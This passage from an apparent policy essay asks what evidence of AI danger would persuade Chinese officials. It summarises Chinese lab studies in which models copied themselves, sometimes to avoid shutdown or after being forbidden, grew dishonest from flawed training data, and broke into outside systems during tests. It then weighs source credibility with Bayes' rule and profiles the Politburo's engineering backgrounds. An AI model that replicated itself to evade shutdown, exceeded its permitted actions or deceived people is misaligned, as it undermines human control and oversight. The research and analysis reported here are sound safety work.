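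The match against Lee Sedol did not start the work either, since the academy had approved the study eleven weeks earlier, though the match may well have sped it up. A week after the last game, Pan Yunhe's group decided to go to the leadership, and it had an answer within four months. Wu doesn't mention AlphaGo when he describes that decision. He traces it to advice from unnamed leaders that AI research should "lay eggs along the way", meaning that it should yield useful products before reaching its final goal. Wu works at Pan Yunhe's university, so he has some reason to credit Chinese engineers over Google. But Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), which summarises a paper by several participants in the plan, also dates the plan from 2015.

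Other pressures also favored a national AI plan. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project in 2015, and the Obama administration published its own AI strategies in 2016. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers treats the plan as a normal product of Chinese development planning, while Paul Triolo and Graham Webster think a science ministry with waning influence was driving it. AlphaGo also didn't make AI a top priority immediately. The government left AI out of the 15 science and technology megaprojects it announced in August 2016, five months after the Seoul match, and the science ministry added it as a sixteenth in May 2017.

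So AlphaGo probably helped a group of well-placed scientists get a hearing for a proposal they were already working on. That is still a significant effect, and it counts against the view that China's leaders respond only to physical machines. But the result was unusually easy to check, because anyone who knew the rules could see who had won without taking Google's word for it. Few safety tests have such clear results.

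But AlphaGo is a discouraging precedent for warnings. It showed that AI was powerful and that foreigners were ahead, and the state responded by investing in AI. The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens, in translation, with talk of seizing "major strategic opportunities" and building a "first-mover advantage". Within months, Beijing's city government was planning an AI park worth 13.8 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) for up to 400 companies, and Hangzhou had launched a park with a fund meant to invest 10 billion yuan.

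The plan did call for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable", and for laws, ethical norms and supervision. Triolo and Webster thought these passages unusually farsighted. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, when resources were ample and regulation minimal. Pan Yunhe's group had a request for investment ready when the leaders were paying attention. For a demonstration of danger to lead to limits, a Chinese group would probably need to have a proposal for them already written.

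### What Chinese laboratories have found

The best-known Chinese experiment on the dangers of AI concerns self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself. A system that could do this would be harder to shut down.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two open-weight models at Fudan University in Shanghai, one from Alibaba and one from the American company Meta. They gave each model the ability to run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself and did not intervene. A trial succeeded only if a separate copy with the same functions as the original was running at the end. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine out of ten trials and Meta's in five, and neither ever refused.

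OpenAI and Google had already given their own, stronger models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. The Fudan scientists reported more danger than the American companies had, and they found some of it in a Chinese product. A sceptic in Beijing would find it hard to dismiss their results as American scaremongering.

Three months later the same group, now larger, extended the test to 32 models from Chinese, American, European and Emirati developers. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of them could copy themselves. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and could run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10 percent of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. In some cases a model working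 on an unrelated task detected plans to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, has tested a wider range of dangers. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed a red line, the laboratory's term for an intolerable level of risk. An official who also read the first Fudan paper would have seen two groups of scientists in the same city reach opposite conclusions about self-replication. The conclusions differed because the Fudan group tested whether a model could copy itself when told to, while the laboratory tested whether it would do so when nobody had mentioned copying.

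Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February with 13 models, eight of them Chinese. They found that if as little as 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data was flawed, the model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects. Reminding AI agents to be safe gave only superficial protection once the agents had started to learn bad habits from their own experience. The models solved easy and moderately hard hacking exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning. That result was out of date by the summer, when AI systems were breaking into real networks, but the laboratory can rerun the exercises whenever a new model comes out.

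Other groups in Beijing do similar work. Zeng Yi, who has warned publicly that superintelligence would be hard to control, is the senior author of *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for severe risks published in February. Concordia AI runs a public monitoring platform that scores Chinese and foreign models side by side on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from November, includes three contributors from Z.ai, one of the companies whose models such tests examine. A company that helps write the rules for assessing risk would find it harder to dismiss the results as foreign propaganda.

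### Whether the findings reached officials

Software evidence has persuaded some Chinese scientists. Zhang Bo, an AI pioneer at Tsinghua who believes that AI must eventually learn by acting in the physical world, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". His evidence was the difficulty of controlling neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes the speech and adds that Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him an incentive to stress the problem. Still, he is a counterexample to the idea that people who believe in embodied AI will discount what happens inside a computer.

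Scientists like Zhang have ways of reaching officials. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018) is the text of a lecture on AI that a professor of computer vision gave to the standing committee of China's legislature. Pan Yunhe went on to chair the government's 27-member advisory committee on AI, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. One of the group leaders in his original study was Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo nine years later. These routes worked for a plan to invest, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has used them to pass on the Fudan or Shanghai results.

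The timing is only weak evidence that this research influenced officials. Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks four months after the first Fudan paper, but he didn't name any. The standards committee TC260 had warned about self-copying models before the paper appeared, so it did not get the idea there. When CAICT added deception and loss of control to its tests in February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory had been testing for deception and self-replication for more than half a year. CAICT may have followed the laboratory's example, but both could have drawn on Western work. The Fudan scientists took the idea of a red line on self-replication partly from the risk policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

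Even officials who accept the findings may not decide to slow down. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that nobody should blunt a spear because it was too sharp, and that the right answer was to build stronger shields. According to Logogram, his academy has produced little safety research.

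### Artificial tests and what replication can answer

The main objection to all this evidence is that researchers create the situation in which the model misbehaves. In the first Fudan study, they told the models to copy themselves. They also reported that a model avoided shutdown by copying itself, but that scenario assumed a malicious user who had added code instructing it to do so. In both cases the model was following instructions, as it would in a staged hack.

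The Shanghai laboratory tried to fix this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 models without telling them to replicate. In one scenario, the researchers put each model in charge of an online service, gave it tools to add or remove copies of itself, and raised the number of users until the service slowed down. Some copying was sensible, so they counted how often a model made more copies than it needed. Over half of the models showed a marked tendency to make too many.

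The abstract's term for this, "uncontrolled self-replication", is strong for what happened in that scenario. The models used a standard command for adding capacity to a service, on machines they had permission to use. An official who ran a data centre might consider this wasteful but not see how it relates to an AI escaping.

Small changes in the instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers forbade using more computing resources, the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet it fell from 100 percent to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. These results alone are open to two interpretations. A critic could say that the test measures how models interpret conflicting orders, because the service still needed rescuing. A supporter could reply that a system that keeps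 copying itself after such an order is exactly what people should worry about.

Repeated testing answers part of the objection. When 11 models from several developers pass the same test, the result can't be a quirk of one company's training, and a Chinese ministry doesn't have to rely on the honesty of any one foreign firm. The Fudan scientists published the software that connected the models to the computer so that others could check their work. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark for self-replication, draws on their results and is meant to make scores from different models comparable.

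But if a test is artificial, repeating it on 32 models does not make it more realistic. The Chinese studies are also less independent than they look. The Shanghai team made its models reason through the same five steps before each action as the Fudan team had. The Fudan scientists say they had changed this part of the set-up from what OpenAI and Google used. A replication would be more convincing if the doubters designed it. Engineers from a sceptical ministry could write the instructions, choose the models and say in advance what result would change their minds.

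People who agree on the results might still disagree about what to do. In the online-service test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in every trial, while none of Anthropic's models did. Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models overshot less often when the researchers let them reason before acting. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Alibaba should train its models better, which would require no agreement with Washington.

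## The case that the source of the evidence matters more than its form

Shanghai AI Laboratory published the test in which Alibaba's model copied itself too often and Anthropic's models did not. If Anthropic had published the same figures, a Chinese official would have had an obvious reason to doubt them.

Doubt about the messenger's motives may matter more than whether the evidence is physical or digital. American companies and officials have reasons to call AI dangerous even if it isn't. A company may want to advertise its product or get rules that shut out cheaper competitors, and an official may want to slow China down. If Beijing assumes such motives, it will discount a wrecked machine as readily as a hacked server. The same evidence would count for much more if it came from a Chinese laboratory.

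### How far a biased warning should change a mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after seeing new evidence, makes this argument exact. It is simplest with odds, where 1 to 9 means one chance in ten:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

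Suppose an official in Beijing puts the odds that the danger is real at 1 to 9. An American company then issues a warning. The official thinks there was a 90 percent chance the company would do this if the danger were real and a 75 percent chance if it were not, because the warning helps its business either way. The warning should therefore multiply the official's odds by 0.90 divided by 0.75, or 1.2.

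Now suppose a Chinese laboratory the official trusts repeats the experiment behind the warning and gets the same result. The official thinks there would be an 80 percent chance of this if the danger were real and a 10 percent chance if it were not, a ratio of 8. The table shows how each piece of evidence, on its own, would change the beliefs of this official and of an American researcher who already thinks the danger is as likely as not.

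| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Official starting at 1 to 9 (10%) | Researcher starting at 1 to 1 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a self-interested rival | 1.2 | 1.2 to 9, about 12% | 1.2 to 1, about 55% |
| Replication by a trusted Chinese laboratory | 8 | 8 to 9, about 47% | 8 to 1, about 89% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what officials in Beijing believe. But the example shows how an honest American could give a true warning and barely change the listener's mind. It would take twelve such warnings to outweigh one trusted replication, and the warnings would have to be independent. Warnings from several American companies with the same motives would not meet that condition.

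A more spectacular demonstration may not help either. Suppose the official sees a 20 percent chance that the Americans would honestly report whatever their experiment showed, and an 80 percent chance that they would stage something alarming regardless. Even with a flawless experiment, an alarming result would be only 1.25 times as likely (1 divided by 0.8) if AI is dangerous as if it is not. If the official raised the chance of honesty to 90 percent, that figure would rise to 10.

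That limit applies only while the audience has to rely on the demonstrator's account. Once Chinese engineers can run the experiment themselves, American honesty hardly matters. The form of the evidence still matters because some kinds are easier for a trusted laboratory to repeat.

A trusted laboratory can also lower an official's belief in the danger. Under the same assumptions, if the Chinese laboratory looked for the danger and did not find it, the official's estimate should fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report, which found that no model had crossed a red line, may have had this effect on anyone in government who read it.

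### How Beijing received the call to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown gave Chinese readers good reason to suspect his motives. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and predicted that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the passage and counts 12 mentions of China in the essay.

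Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the published remarks, he did not deny that AI could escape human control. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

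Later that month the New York Times published Lily Kuo's article on Chinese scepticism. Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), a short Russian summary, says that the authorities and people in the technology industry were wary of the American warnings. The summary in The Straits Times adds that they were also sceptical of American calls to cooperate on AI safety. It also gives reasons for the calm other than distrust of Americans, including faith in strict government control and a culture that sees AI as part of nature.

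The clearest sign that the source matters is that Beijing included a danger in its own updated AI risk framework in the same month that it rejected a warning about that danger from Amodei, an American. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) reports that the framework covers loss of control and the use of AI in biological harm. But Beijing was mainly rejecting Amodei's call for companies to slow down, so the two texts are not a clean comparison.

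### What Chinese critics think Anthropic wants

Some of the criticism was about commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told the Global Times that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously. A state newspaper chose these quotations, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts think in private.

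A fuller version appeared in June in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre. Anthropic had just warned that AI systems might be designing their own successors within two years, and had called for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. The paper notes that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public three days before the warning, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the warning, the company released two new models. In 2023, when it had no share sale to promote, Amodei did not sign the open letter calling for a pause.

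The Fudan researchers were just as suspicious of Anthropic's ties to the American government. They cite a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They also point out that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, do not restrict most foreign intelligence work.

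Much of their case comes from Americans. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" and David Sacks, a White House adviser, on Anthropic's wish to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents how the American companies Palantir and Scale AI warned Washington about a Chinese lead in AI and won lucrative defence contracts. Those warnings were not about AI escaping control, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude from them that American technology companies profit from alarm.

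People can distrust Anthropic and still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Within eighteen months, computer scientists at Fudan published evidence that a Chinese model could copy itself, and another group at the university explained why an American company's warning should not be taken at face value.

### Export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China make the suspicion harder to remove. On 14 May, in the week when Trump met Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper calling for tighter controls on chips and on Chinese access to American models, so that the United States would be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, attacks the paper as an attempt to use political power against cheaper competitors.

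If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in comments to the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A Chinese leader who accepted the warning that AI is dangerous and slowed its development would be doing voluntarily what the chip controls are meant to force.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the controls have reduced trust, but there are signs of lost trust among Chinese engineers. In a post that spread widely in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, found that commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. Chinese engineers have closer contact with American researchers than anyone else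 in China, so they are the best placed to vouch for those researchers.

Zhang thinks many Chinese readers misjudge the Americans. Analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls to work out why American executives act as they do, and miss how sincerely many of those executives believe what they say. A Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years found Amodei's reasoning almost too simple to be true when Zhang explained it. If Zhang is right, the American warnings are stronger evidence than Beijing thinks. But sincerity would not make them fully reliable, because someone with a firm belief may also see danger in ambiguous results.

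The controls also make American claims harder to check, because a Chinese laboratory can't replicate a result on a model it can't use. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department briefly required Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models.

### American evidence that Beijing did not dismiss

Beijing seems to have taken American claims about Mythos seriously, which suggests it doesn't discount everything Americans say. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China privately feared this closed model, which it could not access. This is a journalist's account of private opinion, but it fits the Bayesian argument. Beijing has little reason to suspect Anthropic of inventing a weapon that American intelligence was reportedly already using. Believing in Mythos also doesn't require China to give anything up, and may be a reason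 to build something similar.

The Global Times also repeated several American admissions without disputing them. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) criticised Amodei's proposal, but it listed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests and cited OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Such admissions can lead to lawsuits and regulatory action, so a company is less likely to invent one than to issue a general warning. But the newspaper had its own reason to repeat them, since they embarrass the United States.

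China's leaders seem to discount American claims that AI is powerful, or that American systems have gone wrong, less than they discount the conclusion that China should slow down.

### Sixty-one Chinese reports on four Western essays

Chinese technology media were much less hostile than the foreign ministry, at least until the spring. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, collected 61 mainland sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) presents the results. The forecast "AI 2027" and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" had more than 20 sources each. "Situational Awareness", which called for an American Manhattan Project for AI, had 13, and "Superintelligence Strategy", about states deterring each other from building superintelligence,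 had six.

Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on the essay's argument. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The two most popular essays probably had over a million readers each.

Most of these readers did not see what Amodei had written about China. Competition between the two countries is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent of those covering Amodei's essay did. One financial outlet translated nearly all of his essay but left out the paragraph on the Communist Party. A recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The study attributes such changes mostly to self-censorship by writers and editors, and partly to readers who cared more about technology than geopolitics.

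This complicates the claim that Chinese audiences reject American warnings because they are American. Readers knew that the essays were Western, and many still took them seriously. But the editors had removed the passages that most made the authors look like rivals. By September, when Amodei's plans for holding China back were front-page news, commenters on similar forums were calling Anthropic "techno-fascist". The open rivalry may have made readers more hostile, but the study and Zhang's reading of the forums did not follow the same people over time.

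The study has other limits as evidence of what Beijing believes. A neutral summary doesn't mean that its writer or readers were persuaded. The study did not compare the four essays with any by Chinese authors, so it cannot show how much the nationality of the source mattered. Very little of the coverage came from the state. Citing work by Matt Sheehan, the study suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers pass foreign ideas on to regulators, but it did not trace any of the four essays to an official.

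Chinese calm about AI risk may also have little to do with distrust. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that policymakers and the public were highly optimistic about AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was even advanced enough to run into the risks that worried the Americans. Such optimism and doubt would lower the starting odds a listener gives to AI being dangerous, without changing the likelihood ratio. A trusted messenger would still help an optimist change their mind, but the table shows how much depends on those starting odds.

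### Who could be believed

Andrew Yao would be the best person to deliver the warning, because Xi has publicly praised him and Yao would not need persuading to give it. Xue Lan has lectured to the Politburo, and Zeng Yi runs his own safety tests. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng also joined a panel on the risk of extinction hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders. Several Chinese sites carried a commentary that described the event sympathetically.

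Chinese scientists' foreign contacts help them spread evidence but could make a suspicious security official trust them less. If a scientist is only repeating an American essay, the official learns little more than he would from reading it himself. The scientist's own results would be better evidence. Logogram found some Chinese scientists' remarks on AI risk broadly reasonable but "somewhat fuzzy" in the details, which is another reason to send officials measurements as well as opinions.

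State laboratories can supply the evidence. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank CAICT both test models, and neither gains if Anthropic's share price rises. A Chinese company that reported its own product was dangerous would be even more persuasive, because the report would hurt its sales. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results, according to Lee, though the government could presumably ask to see them.

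Meetings between scientists are a slower route. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The three Americans who went to China in April 2026 spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and met privately with researchers and officials. Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue on loss of control. But they had gone to argue for such dialogue, and two of them had worked for the FBI or the Pentagon, so politeness may have made their hosts seem more persuaded than they were.

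### Testing together

Joint testing would be more convincing, because Chinese officials would not have to choose between an American's word and a Chinese scientist's. Both sides would first agree on the task, the exact instructions and the result that would count as dangerous. Each would then run the test on its own computers, using the same open-weight model, and they would exchange complete records of what the model did. If one side found something alarming, the other would try to reproduce it.

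Fixing the rules in advance stops either side from running a hundred experiments and presenting only the frightening one. In the Bayesian example, this lowers the chance of seeing alarming evidence when there is no danger, which raises the likelihood ratio.

The most capable American models are harder to test because outsiders cannot download them. Testing one thoroughly means sending it thousands of questions and recording the answers. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, starts the same way. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to do this. An American company would therefore have a commercial reason to refuse such testing, and its government might forbid it. Chinese scientists could test the model under supervision in a neutral country and leave with only the results, but they would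 have to trust that their hosts had given them the real model.

The two governments now have at least an official channel where they could raise the idea. Lee writes that after Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a separate line for reporting incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down.

### The scientists have warned before

One objection is that China already has trusted messengers, and they haven't changed much. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI, and in 2024 Yao warned of elimination, but Beijing kept promoting AI. Its "AI+" programme aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and other smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

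Lee's explanation is that the people in China who worry about the most advanced models appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Those agencies care more about political stability, the first concern in the state security minister's essay, and about getting AI into use. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) suggests another reason, that policy depends mainly on how confident the leaders are in Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. If so, even evidence from an ideal source would affect policy only when those conditions were right.

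One reply is that policy has changed, though mostly in documents and speeches. Official risk frameworks now include loss of control, and during his September visit Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control". Chinese experts may have contributed to this, but so may foreign debates and the incidents of 2026. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* finds that the party leadership increasingly takes Chinese experts' concerns about AI into account. But the concerns it describes include wasteful competition between provinces and too much reliance on the technology, and a government can accept these more easily than the idea that it should stop building better models.

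For most of those years the scientists also had arguments but little evidence, and the first Fudan results on self-replication came out only in December 2024. Whether replicated Chinese evidence can change policy is still largely untested. A scientist's calculations have had great influence in Beijing before. Many historians credit the missile engineer Song Jian with helping to bring about the one-child policy.

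But the reply doesn't support the strongest version of the argument, that the right messenger is enough. Bayes' rule describes belief but doesn't account for what a government could lose by acting on it. An official whose belief rose from 10 percent to 47 percent might support more testing at home but still oppose slowing down while American companies continued.

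## Whether an engineering education changes what leaders find convincing

Officials' training may also affect how readily they change their minds about AI. The argument that Beijing needs physical proof assumes that China's leaders are engineers and still think like engineers. The Westerner who commented on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* wrote in 2023 that most senior leaders had engineering backgrounds. That was true twenty years earlier but no longer was by then.

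### What the seven members of the Standing Committee studied

Cheng Li (2022), in *Chinese Technocrats 2.0*, defines a technocrat as a leader who trained in engineering or natural science and also worked in the profession. The work experience matters here because people probably learn to distrust an untested design mainly by building things that fail.

The table combines the official biographies in Xinhua's *Brief introductions of members of CPC central leading bodies* (2022) with fuller accounts of individual careers, including profiles from Brookings (2022), an American think tank.

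| Member | Main early subject | Early work | Later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chemical engineering | Secretary to a defence minister | Doctorate in law (Marxist theory), part-time |
| Li Qiang | Agricultural mechanization | Irrigation station and tool factory, before university | Management, world economics, MBA |
| Zhao Leji | Philosophy | Commerce department of Qinghai province | Central Party School |
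| Wang Huning | International politics | University teaching | None listed |
| Cai Qi | Political education | Party offices in Fujian province | Doctorate in political economy, part-time |
| Ding Xuexiang | Forging technology | Materials research institute in Shanghai | Master's in administration, part-time |
| Li Xi | Chinese literature | Party offices in Gansu province | MBA |

Three of the seven studied engineering, but only Ding worked in the field after graduating, and he is a borderline case. Cheng Li counts him as a technocrat because he spent 17 years at the Shanghai institute. The official career record in China Daily's *Ding Xuexiang* (2017) lists him as a researcher for only the first two of those years. He then ran the institute's general office, its Communist Youth League branch and its publicity department, and returned to head his old research section from 1992 to 1994.

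Ding has more influence over technology than his sixth-place rank suggests, because he heads the party's science and technology commission. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society sees the appointment as a sign that Xi now delegates more policymaking to trusted aides (South China Morning Post, *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*). Ding's engineering training may have influenced his "gray rhino" warning at Davos, but Chinese leaders rarely write such speeches alone.

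Xi's own degree is weaker evidence than it looks. He studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua from 1975 to 1979, according to Brookings. He entered near the end of the Cultural Revolution, when universities admitted students on the recommendation of their work units, without an entrance examination. The sociologist Joel Andreas describes in *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009) how radicals at Tsinghua shortened courses in this period and sent students to learn in factories and on farms. Such a course might have taught Xi to respect working machinery more than theory, but he left with much less technical knowledge than earlier Tsinghua engineers. His first job after graduating was as a minister's secretary, and he has worked in politics ever since.

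The Diplomat's *The Re-Emergence of an Aerospace Clique in Chinese Politics* (2022) calls Xi's engineering background "questionable". His official 2022 biography mentions his law doctorate but not chemical engineering. This probably reflects a convention of listing only the latest degree, because the same document gives Ding's master's but omits his earlier degree in forging.

### How the share of engineers has changed

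In 2002 all nine members of the Standing Committee were engineers by training. The party leader, Hu Jintao, was a hydraulic engineer, and the premier, Wen Jiabao, was a geological engineer. Technocrats then nearly disappeared from the top before making a partial return. The figures up to 2017 come from Cheng Li. Those in the last two rows are based on official biographies, using the same definition.

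| Politburo | Technocrats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| 2007 | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| 2012 | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2 of 25 | 8% |
| October 2022 | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| October 2026 | 6 of 22 | 27% |

Cheng Li attributes most of the decline to Hu, who promoted people from the Communist Youth League, many of whom had studied law, management or party affairs. Engineers returned under Xi, but by a different route. Many had run large state companies in aerospace, weapons or nuclear power, and commentators nicknamed the aerospace group the "cosmos club", according to China-US Focus' *The Rapid Rise of the Cosmos Club in the Xi Jinping Era*. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* found that five of the 13 people who joined the Politburo in 2022 had a background in military engineering.

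Yu (2023), in *China's new scientists*, also counted five, but defined the group as prominent scientists. They were Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun from the space programme, the nuclear engineer Li Ganjie, the environmental scientist Chen Jining and Zhang Guoqing from the arms industry. Adding Ding and Liu Guozhong brings the total to seven. Liu studied shell fuse design, but a stricter count might leave him out because his title, assistant engineer, is a junior one.

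Where others saw a return of the technocrats, Lam (2022), in *The 20th Party Congress*, described the new leaders as largely apparatchiks with expertise in fields such as ideology and propaganda. He was mainly complaining about a lack of economists, but his description also fits the numbers, since 17 of the 24 members were not technocrats.

In July 2026 the party expelled one of the seven, Ma, a former commander of the space programme, for offences that included taking bribes, according to Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026). He was the third Politburo member to be purged since 2022, and Associated Press' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in Xi's anti-corruption campaign* (2026) notes that the other two were generals. On 29 October the Central Committee added one member to the Politburo, Zhang Shengmin. He is a general in the Rocket Force who made his career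 in political work and internal discipline rather than engineering, as 吳 (2026) explains in *實證「從嚴治黨」！中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選入政治局創32年來第2例*.

The purge has affected technocrats more heavily below the Politburo. Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026) names Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister with an aerospace background, among those expelled. The list in Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) also includes Lei Fanpei, Yuan Jie and Yu Jianfeng, who had run state aerospace and nuclear companies. The official reasons were corruption and indiscipline, and nothing suggests that the party has turned against engineers as such. None of the seven Standing Committee members was on the list.

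The Politburo's membership will change again after the next party congress, which will meet in the second half of 2027, according to Loo (2026) in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Anyone designing a demonstration around the current members' education would have about a year to use it.

The engineers who remain also learned to judge evidence in different ways. The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026) notes that Yuan was chief designer of the Shenzhou spacecraft and that Li Ganjie headed the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Spacecraft designers rely heavily on physical tests, but a nuclear regulator must also judge accidents that have never happened, largely by calculating how likely each chain of failures is. Someone with that regulatory experience might take a careful calculation about AI more seriously than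 a live demonstration of a machine failing.

### Whether education predicts what leaders do

Dan Wang's *Breakneck* (2025), the best-known recent book on the subject, contrasts an American "lawyerly society" with a Chinese "engineering state". Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China for years, argues that engineers in power build quickly and treat social problems as engineering problems. His examples of the second habit include the one-child policy and the pandemic lockdowns.

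Both examples fit poorly with a theory based on leaders' degrees. The party adopted the one-child policy in 1980. Two years later, according to Cheng Li, technocrats still made up only 2 percent of the Central Committee, and only one cabinet minister was a technocrat. The engineers' committee of 2002 inherited the policy and kept it. The Politburo that ordered the lockdowns in 2020 had two technocrats among its 25 members. Wang could reply that engineering is a habit of the whole Chinese state and doesn't depend on who is in charge. That may be right, but then we can infer little from the leaders' degrees about what would persuade them.

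Studies across many countries have found that leaders' backgrounds have some effect. *The impact of political leaders' profession and education on reforms* (Axel Dreher and colleagues, 2009) compared the careers of more than 500 heads of government in about 70 countries with market reforms between 1970 and 2002. Former entrepreneurs and professional scientists opened up their economies more than other leaders did. The results were less robust for education than for profession, which suggests that Cheng Li is right to ask whether a leader ever practised the profession they trained for.

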